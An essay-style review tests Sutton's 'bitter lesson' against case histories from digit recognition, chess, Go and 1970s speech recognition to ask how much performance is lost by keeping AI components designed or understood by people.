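# The bitter lesson as evidence about the cost of hand-designed, understood components

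## What the bitter lesson claims and what it could show about understood components

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat systems that rely on their builders' knowledge of the task. The name comes from a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award and is best known for his work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

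Some people want to build AI systems out of parts that humans designed and can explain. Sutton's essay did not address whether this makes the systems perform worse. In his cases, though, the losing methods were often built from such parts, so the record might seem to show that it does.

### Sutton's argument

Compute, in what follows, means the number of arithmetic operations spent on training or running a system. A general method is a procedure that works across tasks and improves as compute grows. Sutton names two that seem to improve without limit, search and learning. The lesson rests on four historical observations, which Sutton gives in this order:

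1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it gives the researcher personal satisfaction.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

"The Bitter Lesson" uses chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as its cases. The lesson is bitter because researchers preferred the approach that lost each time.

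Sutton attributes the pattern to a mismatch of time scales. The price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a researcher planning a project takes the available computer as given. On a fixed computer, adding knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result. If, for illustration, the price halves every two years, the same budget buys almost three times as much compute at the end of a three-year project and about a thousand times as much after twenty years. An improvement that looked large during the project can be trivial compared with the gains from that much more compute.

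This explains why knowledge would stop mattering. Sutton gives two further reasons why it would do harm. First, researchers who spend time encoding knowledge have less time for using computation, and they become committed to the approach they have invested in. Second, encoded knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other, but in practice they tend to".

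Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only "meta-methods", his word for methods that find knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries and building them into machines.

### Reading a digit by rule and by training

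A programmer who wants a computer to read handwritten digits might begin with rules, such as that a 9 has a loop at the top and a vertical stroke at the bottom right. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, starts from this idea but quickly drops it, because every precise version of the rule needs exceptions and special cases. A cruder rule is easy to write. Michael Nielsen, who wrote the textbook, computed the average darkness of the images of each digit and had a program guess the digit whose average was closest to the darkness of a new image. It got 22.25% of 10,000 test images right, where random guessing gets about 10%. Anyone can explain every guess the program makes, but running it on a faster computer would not make it more accurate.

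The alternative is to let a program infer rules from labelled examples. The textbook's network takes the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, feeds them to 30 intermediate units, and feeds those to ten output units, one per digit. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by adjustable numbers $w$, called weights, adds a constant $b$, and squashes the result to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{output} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

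The network starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent. This procedure takes a small batch of images, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In 30 passes through 50,000 images, the network's accuracy reached 95.42%. The program is 74 lines long, and none of those lines is about loops or strokes.

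This network has 23,860 adjustable numbers, and those 30 passes take roughly a hundred billion arithmetic operations. With 100 intermediate units instead of 30, each pass takes over three times as much compute, and accuracy rose to 96.59%. These are best-of-three results, and readers who repeated the larger experiment reported considerable variation. The example only illustrates the lesson on a small scale, because nobody put years of work into the hand-written side.

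Search means generating candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. In chess the candidates are sequences of moves. In the digit program, Nielsen searched by hand for a good step size for gradient descent. With a step size of 0.001, the larger network reached only 21% after 30 passes; at 3.0 it reached the 96.59% just mentioned; at 100 the smaller network did no better than guessing. A computer can run such trials on its own, and it can run more of them with more compute.

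Inductive bias is anything in a learning system that makes it favour some solutions before it sees data. The textbook's network has very little that is specific to images. Nothing in it marks which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, built in considerably more. Their network, which read zip codes from US mail, connects each first-layer unit to a 5-by-5 patch of the image. In addition, 576 units connected to different patches share a single set of 26 weights, on the reasoning that a feature detector useful in one place is likely to be useful in another. The network's 98,442 connections depend on 2,578 free parameters. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4% of the test characters.

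Le Cun and colleagues' network learned the weights of its first layers, which people had chosen by hand in the group's earlier work. But the team held that a network generalises well only if its architecture contains "a certain amount of a priori knowledge" about the problem. Sutton counts the kind of weight sharing their network used, called convolution, among the few notions that survive in modern vision systems. Yet convolution builds in a symmetry, that a shape stays the same shape when it moves across the image, and symmetries are on Sutton's list of things to leave out. The vision case therefore supports building in less knowledge, but not building in none.

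### The soft and the hard reading

Researchers disagree about how much the essay claims. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings that circulate in machine learning. The soft reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all you need. Rogers, who works on natural language processing, doubts that many in that field seriously hold the hard version, because large language models still make factual errors and confuse instructions with the text they are processing. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient network design, traces the slogan "scale is all you need" to how readers received the essay, perhaps by misreading it, and argues that scaling alone is not enough.

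Only the soft reading has much support in Sutton's text. He asks for better methods of search and learning, which leaves researchers plenty to design. An argument about understood components also requires only the soft reading. The hard reading would make the design of every component nearly irrelevant, understood or not.

Rogers points out that the soft reading also has a gap, because it leaves unclear whose knowledge is meant. Sutton wrote about researchers encoding what they know, but a language model takes in an enormous amount of human knowledge from its training text. Sutton has since called it an open question whether such models fit the lesson. Rogers points to developers who select training data to do well on chosen benchmarks, and compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of language patterns by hand, except that developers now supply examples of each pattern.

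### Design, knowledge and understanding

Participants in the debate tend to conflate three properties of a component, though a component can easily have some of them without the others. People may have designed it by hand, specifying how it works. It may contain a lot of task knowledge that people supplied. And people may understand it, meaning that they can explain and predict its behaviour, whoever or whatever designed it. A chess program's rule for valuing a rook, written with a grandmaster's help, has all three properties, which makes them easy to confuse.

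Gradient descent is a hand-designed procedure that fits on one line and applies to both digit and speech recognition. But no person chooses the weights of the network it trains, and *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* acknowledges that when weights are discovered automatically, we have no immediate explanation of how the network works.

Some components have a human designer but neither of the other properties. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried new versions of one layer of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. The usual layer multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). One of the new versions, SwiGLU, multiplies the input by two matrices, passes one result through a smooth curve, and multiplies the two results number by number. With model size and compute held equal, the error in filling in missing text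 (log-perplexity, where lower is better) fell from 1.677 to 1.636. Nothing in the design is specific to language, and Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

SwiGLU became a standard part of open language models, and researchers are still working out why it helps. Engineers had used this human-designed component for six years before Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offered even a partial explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They study two-layer networks in a simplified regime where the speed at which training converges depends on the ratio of a single matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A smaller ratio means faster training. For $n$ random training examples with $d$ input dimensions, the ratio grows like $n/d$ without the product of two signals and like $n/d^2$ with it. In their experiments,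 the gap between training error and test error stays about the same, so the benefit seems to lie in faster training.

The reverse case is a component that people understand although no one designed it or gave it any task knowledge. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined small transformers that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with $p$ hours. The networks had found a trigonometric method. They represent each number as an angle and turn addition into rotation about a circle, using identities such as

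$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by inspecting the weights and by deleting parts of the computation to see what broke.

For some time, analysts could not explain networks that learned modular multiplication in the same way, and those networks looked messier inside. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool the analysts used. A transform suited to multiplication shows that the same kind of network converts multiplication into addition by taking logarithms on the clock. On a clock with seven hours, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. These are toy tasks, and large models may well contain nothing so tidy, but the example shows that people can come to understand an opaque component by analyzing it better, without changing it or reducing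 its performance.

Language models are the remaining case. People filled them with knowledge through text, but specified none of the individual weights and can explain only fragments of what those weights do. This is human knowledge in Rogers's wide sense, but not built-in knowledge in the strict sense, because the model learned it. Knowledge is also distinct from narrowness. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but adds that a protein-folding system still gains from concentrating on proteins, even as its builders need to know less and less about them.

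### From the lesson to a price on understanding

With the three properties apart, the argument that understanding is expensive looks like this:

1. Systems rich in built-in knowledge lost to general methods that used more compute.
2. They lost because of the built-in knowledge.
3. Components that people understand need such knowledge.
4. Therefore, requiring people to understand a system's components costs performance.

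The amount given up, whether in performance, compute or time, is the legibility cost.

Case histories and long-run statistics are evidence about whether knowledge-rich systems lost, but the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Nielsen, in notes on Sutton's essay, points out that nobody builds operating systems or pocket calculators by deep learning, and that human understanding has contributed far more to progress in factoring large integers than faster hardware has. Excluding these examples as non-AI problems would bring the meaning of "AI" close to "whatever hand-written programs do badly". Nielsen also objects that Sutton's word "ultimately" doesn't specify a time frame. Built-in knowledge that loses after twenty years may have been the right choice until then.

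The historical record is weak evidence about why those systems lost, because the winners came later and had more compute, and often more data, any of which could account for the result. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, criticises the debate for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations, and classes Sutton's argument as historical. Better evidence would come from training two systems on the same data with the same compute and varying only the built-in structure. The comparison should be repeated at several scales, because Sutton expects the advantage of built-in structure to fade as compute grows. Tasks where built-in knowledge still wins also count against the causal claim. If the main harm came from researchers spending years on the wrong thing, as Sutton partly suggests, that harm was to the research programme and is weak evidence about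 the component.

The step from knowledge to understanding looks the weakest. When Sutton writes of "human understanding" in chess, he means understanding of the game, and a person can understand chess without understanding the program that plays it, or the reverse. Machine-made designs that people can read are direct counterexamples. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs with language models, found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule is human-readable code, and the company lists interpretability and predictability among its advantages. Machine-made designs are not always so readable, though. Google DeepMind (2026) described a circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed for Google's next AI chips as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that engineers put it directly into the silicon.

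A defender of the argument can appeal to Sutton's remark about complexity instead of relying on the point about built-in knowledge. If what a capable system must contain is irredeemably complex, then any component simple enough for people to understand leaves something out, no matter who designed it. This version is harder to dismiss. Reverse-engineered toy networks are little evidence against it, because the tasks they perform, such as modular addition, are simple to begin with. A test would compare components built to be understood with the best opaque ones, on hard tasks and with equal budgets.

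Such comparisons are also the only way to learn how large the legibility cost is, because the premises, even if all true, establish only its direction. Shazeer's experiment includes a small comparison of this kind. It tests a variant called the bilinear layer, which omits the smooth curve and keeps the plain product of two matrix multiplications. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) shows that people can partly read such a layer from its weights. In a trained digit classifier, two of the main patterns for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at different positions. In Shazeer's test the bilinear layer scored 1.648, against 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.677 for ReLU, so it kept about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. However, the 0.012 gap between the bilinear layer and SwiGLU is based on one full-length run per design, and the readable strokes come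 from a digit classifier far simpler than a language model.

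## Chess and Go: what was hand-built and what replaced it

Chess and Go are the first two cases in Sutton's essay. A program for either game has to search through possible moves and replies. Neither game is small enough to play out in full, so the program also has to judge the positions where the search stops. Its knowledge of good play can come from experts, from records of human games or from games against itself. Programmers replaced these components separately, sometimes decades apart, and the results of the famous matches don't show which replacement was decisive.

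### Deep Blue's search and its 8,000 features

Sutton attributes the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to "massive, deep search". The usual search method in chess, alpha-beta, assumes that each side plays its best move, and it stops examining a move once it finds a reply that refutes that move. IBM's Deep Blue ran this search on 480 purpose-built chips. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), by the machine's builders, reports an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, and close to 200 million in quiet positions.

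By then, deep search had for years been beating programs that used chess knowledge to decide which moves to ignore. *Computer Chess and Search* describes a play-off in which Belle, a deep-searching machine, convincingly beat one of the last of these selective programs. Cray Blitz, which won the 1983 world championship, had also started out selective, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk of missing something. These results counted against using knowledge to narrow the search, but programs could also use it to judge how good a position was, and Deep Blue had a great deal of knowledge of that kind.

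Each chip in the 1997 Deep Blue recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board, gave each one a value and added the values up. People had created and tuned the large majority of these by hand. After Kasparov beat the 1996 version 4–2, the team decided that the search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, which had used about 6,400 patterns. They added some of the new patterns to fix specific weaknesses seen in the lost games or in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. The team also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 3.5–2.5 win in the rematch which change mattered more.

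Michael Nielsen uses one feature to show how detailed this knowledge was. A rook moves in straight lines, so it is worth more on a file (a column of the board) that no pawn blocks. Deep Blue looked up the rook's value on each file in a table, based on factors such as whether an enemy pawn stood there and how central the file was. Normally a rook behind its own pawn gets little credit. But pawns capture diagonally, so a pawn that can take an enemy pawn may soon leave the file and open it. Deep Blue therefore treated such a pawn as half transparent and gave the rook about half the value of an open file. According to Campbell and colleagues, this was critically important in the second game of the match, which Deep Blue won.

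Nielsen concludes that Deep Blue was a hybrid that succeeded through expert knowledge as well as search. Work on its predecessor, Deep Thought 2, supports this. The older hardware could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, which often lead to drawn endgames. The team added a software patch to recognise them and kept it even though it slowed the machine down and made its search less reliable, because the added knowledge was worth more than the lost speed. Nielsen also guesses that in 1997 Deep Blue would have "trounced" a self-taught program like the later AlphaZero, though he admits he has no evidence for this.

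Deep Blue also shows that a system can be hand-designed without being fully understood. A chess player could follow any one of its features, but there were 8,000 of them, which made their relative values hard to set. When the team used a program to tune the weights for the pawns sheltering a king, they found that the hand-set values had been systematically too low.

### Patterns and random games in Go

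A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and a typical Go position has about 250. Go games also last longer, and researchers thought writing a Go evaluation function like Deep Blue's was intractable. One early program, NeuroGo, used a neural network whose structure reflected Go concepts such as territory and the connections between stones. It reached a weak amateur level.

The breakthrough was Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced for Go in 2006. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a given position to the end and counts who wins. It then plays more of its later games from the moves that have done well, so the tree of examined positions grows mainly along those moves. The program needs no hand-written evaluation, because the rules determine who won each game. Monte Carlo tree search is a general method in Sutton's sense and soon spread to planning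 and scheduling.

The strongest of these programs still used hand-made patterns to choose moves in the quick games and to steer the tree search, and they reached strong amateur level. Sutton's claim that efforts to exploit human knowledge of Go "proved irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale is therefore too strong for the first ten years of large-scale search in Go.

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search but changed how the search chose moves and evaluated positions. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes two main networks. The policy network learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million positions, and suggested which moves to search. The value network learned to predict the winner from self-play games, and evaluated positions. Running the policy network took 3 milliseconds, compared with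 2 microseconds for the simple pattern-based player that AlphaGo used for quick simulated games. AlphaGo therefore evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, but used much more computation on each. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, then beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0.

Several hand-built components were still in there, and the paper reports what some of them were worth:

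- The quick games still used small hand-made patterns. AlphaGo could play without them, relying on the value network alone, but a half-and-half mixture of the two judgements won at least 95% of its games against either alone.
- The networks received 48 planes of input describing the board. Most restated facts that follow from the rules, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones. One gave the result of a "ladder", a chase across the board that ends in capture. With all these inputs the policy network predicted 57.0% of expert moves, and with only the raw board and move history 55.7%. The gap is small, but small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.
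- Earlier programs had forced their networks to treat rotated and reflected boards identically. Silver and colleagues write that this may help small networks but hurts larger ones, which need to detect specific asymmetric patterns. They showed the network rotated boards instead, and left its internal structure free.

The symmetry case comes closest of these to Sutton's prediction, because the same true knowledge helped or hurt depending on the network's size and where people added that knowledge.

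### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero removed the human games, the hand-made patterns and the specialised inputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a single network from random weights and let it play itself. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and a prediction of the result, $v$. The tree search uses both to look ahead, and usually arrives at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, than the network had offered. When the game ends, with the result $z$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

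$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the prediction towards the real result, the second pushes the network's moves towards those the search selected, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

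The table gives playing strength in Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three quarters of the game points. The figure for Crazy Stone, a leading program before AlphaGo, comes from a chart by DeepMind (2017), and the others come from Silver and colleagues.

| Program | Where its Go knowledge came from | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Hand-made patterns guiding tree search | about 1,900 |
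| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, self-play, hand-made features | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | The same, with larger networks | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | The same features and human games, with Zero's network design and algorithm | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Rules and self-play only | 5,185 |

The AlphaGo Master row is the most informative, although the 100–0 result is better known. Master used the same hand-made features and quick simulated games as AlphaGo Lee, and it started from human data. Yet it was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee and only 327 points weaker than AlphaGo Zero, so more than three quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero came with the human knowledge still in place. The remaining 327 points are only a rough estimate of how much that knowledge held the program back, because the tournament compared finished programs rather than matched training runs.

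Much of the rest came from better general design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games and found that residual connections, an image-recognition technique that lets signals skip layers, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. People designed both changes, but neither contains any knowledge of Go. David Silver, who led the project, made a similar point in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, saying that "algorithms matter much more" than big data and massive computation. The computation was still massive, since at 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take a single machine about twelve years.

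To test human games as a source of knowledge, the team also trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong amateurs. This network played better at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. At the end of the three-day run, the self-taught network was worse at predicting professionals' moves (49.0% against 54.3%) but better at predicting who would win their games (an error of 0.177 against 0.207). The experiment compared imitation with self-play, so it doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful. Human games, like a language model's training text, are also not built-in knowledge in the strict sense.

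AlphaGo Zero kept some built-in knowledge, which the paper lists. The program had the exact rules and used them to simulate moves during the search. Its network treated the board as a 19-by-19 image, and its training used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equally good. It had no built-in knowledge of ladders, which human beginners learn in their first lessons and which AlphaGo Zero learned only late in training. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

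### KataGo and the discount from built-in knowledge

AlphaZero's main Go run used 5,000 of Google's chips for several days, or about 41 chip-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years (GPUs are the graphics chips on which most networks train). KataGo, the program described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), passed ELF's strength with 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF's total. It also starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu built some knowledge of Go back into it.

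Some of this knowledge went into the inputs. KataGo's network receives the results of ladders, the number of empty points next to each group, and the areas that are provably safe from capture. The rest went into the training targets. AlphaZero's network learns only who won, which is one noisy bit of information per game. KataGo's network also has to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the ownership target locates the error in that corner, which the result alone can't do. Wu notes that, more generally, predicting the parts of an outcome should help when the outcome is made of parts.

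To find out what each technique contributed, Wu repeated the first two days of training, removing one technique each time. The last column shows how many times longer training took to reach the same strength without that technique.

| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort from move to move | No | 1.37 times |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing its traces from the targets | No | 1.25 times |
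| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and two small endgame rules | Yes | 1.55 times |

Together, the general techniques reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.6, and the Go-specific ones by about 2.6. (The combined factor for all six is 9.1, and Wu attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in implementation and to the short test runs.) If the price of compute halves every two years, waiting a little under three years would save as much as the Go-specific knowledge does. That is a long wait for a volunteer with a few dozen GPUs but not for a field with a long horizon, so Sutton and Wu could both be right.

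Hand-designed components might save less compute, or even hold the program back, as training grows. Wu's runs are too short to settle this, although predicting ownership and score still helped at the end, when the program played at about the level of a human professional. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo's later networks were trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about thirty times as much as the original run, and still used hand-engineered features, so KataGo's developers had apparently not found these features worth removing.

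### Stockfish changes its evaluator

In chess, the older kind of engine stayed competitive after AlphaZero's success. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, still combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation like Deep Blue's. Experts had written the evaluation, and Stockfish's developers had tuned it through huge numbers of test games. By 2020 Stockfish had a serious rival in Leela Chess Zero, an open project modeled on AlphaZero. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports that Leela won a final between the two that year.

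In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network"), to evaluate positions. The design came from shogi programs. A move changes only one or two pieces, so most of the sums in the network's first layer stay the same from one position to the next. The program updates only the sums that change, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The network learned from the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions.

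This swap is unusually clean evidence because the two versions had the same search, hardware and time on the clock, and differed in whether people had written the evaluation or a network had learned it. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 92.8 Elo over 60,000 fast games, of which the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. With more time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89.5. The margin of error is about two points either way. The new version won even though it searched at half the old speed, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The Stockfish project estimated in 2021 that the engine had gained about 80 Elo a year over the previous five years, so the initial gain from replacing the hand-written evaluation was equal to roughly a year of progress.

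Stockfish's hand-built evaluation did not disappear at once. The same month, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers found that they could gain another 20 Elo by using the network only when the two sides had about equal material. In lopsided positions, the old evaluation was good enough, and faster. For a while, the project's strongest program therefore combined understood and opaque components. As the networks improved, the developers used the old evaluation for a smaller share of positions. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210526-2321* (2021) records one patch that extended the network's use to more positions, on the grounds that better evaluation made up for the lost speed.

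Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. That gap gives the network an expected score of about 81% against the old evaluation, up from about 63%. Part of the increase is probably because the developers put less effort into a component they expected to remove. Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the hand-written evaluation, used a second, smaller network for easily decided positions.

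The search, by contrast, is still hand-written. It uses alpha-beta, with many rules for spending less time on unpromising moves. One of these, null-move pruning, checks whether a side would still be doing well if it skipped its turn, and if so stops searching that line. Deep Blue's designers left such pruning out because they lacked evidence that it was safe, but later thought it might have helped considerably. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, also corrects the network's evaluations using patterns it finds during the search. So people still use knowledge to narrow the search, the approach that lost in the 1980s, but the developers now test each rule over thousands of games.

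Some hand-chosen knowledge has also returned to the evaluation as input to the network, and training determines how much weight it gets. Stockfish 18 added "threat inputs", which mark the pieces under attack, and the release as a whole gained up to 46 Elo. Version 19, released in September, removed the redundant threat inputs, added new ones for pairs of pawns, retired the second network and gained up to 44 Elo more (Stockfish, 2026). KataGo's ladder inputs work in the same way.

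This mixture leads computer chess in 2026. In Season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero 57.5–42.5 (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). In Season 29 it beat a newer engine, Reckless, for its twelfth title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). The score was 59–41 (forum thread, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026).

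Stockfish's networks now train on more than 100 billion positions that Leela Chess Zero has evaluated, so Stockfish's judgement of positions comes largely from AlphaZero's more general method. The hand-written part makes that judgement fast to use. Stockfish's success is therefore not a victory for hand-built search over the general method.

### What exact rules and free games make possible

Both games suit general methods unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can simulate any line of play without error. Every finished game has a definite result, so the program can label its own training data. AlphaGo had a collection of about 160,000 human games, while AlphaGo Zero generated 29 million games in its 40-day run. A developer with more compute can generate more data instead of relying on built-in knowledge. General methods have less of an advantage over built-in knowledge where feedback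 is slow or data is scarce, as in much of science and medicine.

The same conditions make games a good place to measure how a component affects performance. Researchers in few other fields can swap one part, run 60,000 trials and measure the effect to within two points. Even in chess, though, they need regressions of playing strength on compute to estimate how much of the long-run progress came from faster machines. The Stockfish figures are the nearest thing in this history to a measure of how much performance is lost by keeping a component legible. They put the loss from keeping one particular hand-written evaluation at about 90 Elo in 2020 and 250 by 2023. The test did not include a machine-learned evaluation that was required to be readable by people, which might have lost much less.

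Elo also counts only wins, draws and losses against the opponents a program has played. KataGo's Elo was far above human level when *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained programs to exploit it, and they beat it. Its rating had not revealed the weakness. Finding such failures in advance is one of the main reasons for wanting to understand a component, and measuring only the Elo lost by using understandable components leaves that benefit out.

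## Speech, vision and language: features and rules against learned models

A Go program can produce its own training games, but a program that learns speech, vision or language needs recordings, photographs or text that people have made. Early researchers in these fields had few such examples and built their own knowledge into their programs instead. They designed features, which turn a raw signal into a short description, and wrote rules about how sounds, shapes or words combine. Learned models have since replaced most of these features and rules, but they learned from large collections of human-made examples, so people still argue about whether their success counts against relying on human knowledge.

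### Who won the 1976 speech contest

In 1971 a study group advising DARPA, the US defence research agency, set a five-year goal for machines that understand speech. A system had to handle connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary, misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences, and use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) recounts that the group recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from acoustics to meaning.

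In Sutton's version, systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost this contest to hidden Markov models, which were statistical and "did much more computation". The first half of the history fits his account quite well. Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning, which proposed and rejected guesses about what the speaker had said. For spoken chess moves, the meaning module used the board position to reject interpretations that made no sense. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated at the same university in 1974, was a hidden Markov model. It put all its knowledge into a single network, in which each path was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence, and it searched every path in parallel. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that, over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51% of sentences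 wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran roughly 5 to 10 times slower.

Harpy, a third Carnegie Mellon system, beat Dragon and was the only system to meet the goals in full. In his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, Lowerre (1976) worked out which design choices had mattered in Hearsay-I and Dragon and combined the best of them. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped its transition probabilities, which measure how likely one sound is to follow another. It also replaced Dragon's search of every path with beam search, which at each step discards any path that scores too far below the best one.

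The programme ended with four systems that could run on a vocabulary of about 1,000 words:

| System | Average number of words that could come next | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 105 | 76% | 92 |

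The tasks differed in difficulty, as the second column shows, so only the two Carnegie Mellon systems, which shared a task, are directly comparable. Harpy made fewer errors than Hearsay-II with a third of the computation. It used the least computation of the four systems, which is the opposite of Sutton's description.

Harpy also contained a lot of human knowledge. Its builders supplied a grammar, a graph of the possible pronunciations of every word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A program took 13 hours to expand these into a network of 15,000 nodes. Lowerre had partly automated the learning of pronunciations and sound templates from recordings, but people had specified the overall structure. Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon group, called the project one of the few in AI where adding knowledge had demonstrably made a system faster and more accurate.

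Sutton's account is still partly right. Huang and colleagues group Harpy with Dragon and the later statistical systems because all of them used one fairly simple principle to search for the best overall explanation of the sound. They contrast these systems with Hearsay, which used semi-independent modules. (Two of the colleagues, Baker and Reddy, are describing systems they built themselves.) Harpy's knowledge also made it hard to extend. Reddy wrote that its network needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily to vocabularies of over 10,000 words. In the 1976 contest, a simple search beat a complicated organisation of knowledge, but the knowledge itself stayed in place, and statistical learning won only later.

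### Hidden Markov models and the features they needed

A speech recogniser receives a series of sound measurements $X$ and looks for the words $W$ that make $P(X\mid W)\,P(W)$ largest. The first factor says how well the words explain the sound, and the second how likely anyone is to say those words. In a hidden Markov model, speech passes through a chain of states that the recogniser cannot observe directly, such as the beginning, middle and end of a phoneme. Let $a_{ij}$ be the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $b_j(x_t)$ the probability (strictly, the density) that state $j$ produces the sound measured at time $t$. The score of the best path that ends in state $j$ at time $t$ is then

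$$\delta_t(j)=\max_i\left[\delta_{t-1}(i)\,a_{ij}\right]\,b_j(x_t)$$

The recogniser computes this for every state at each hundredth of a second of speech, then reads the words off the best path at the end. Harpy did almost the same thing, but treated all permitted transitions as equally good.

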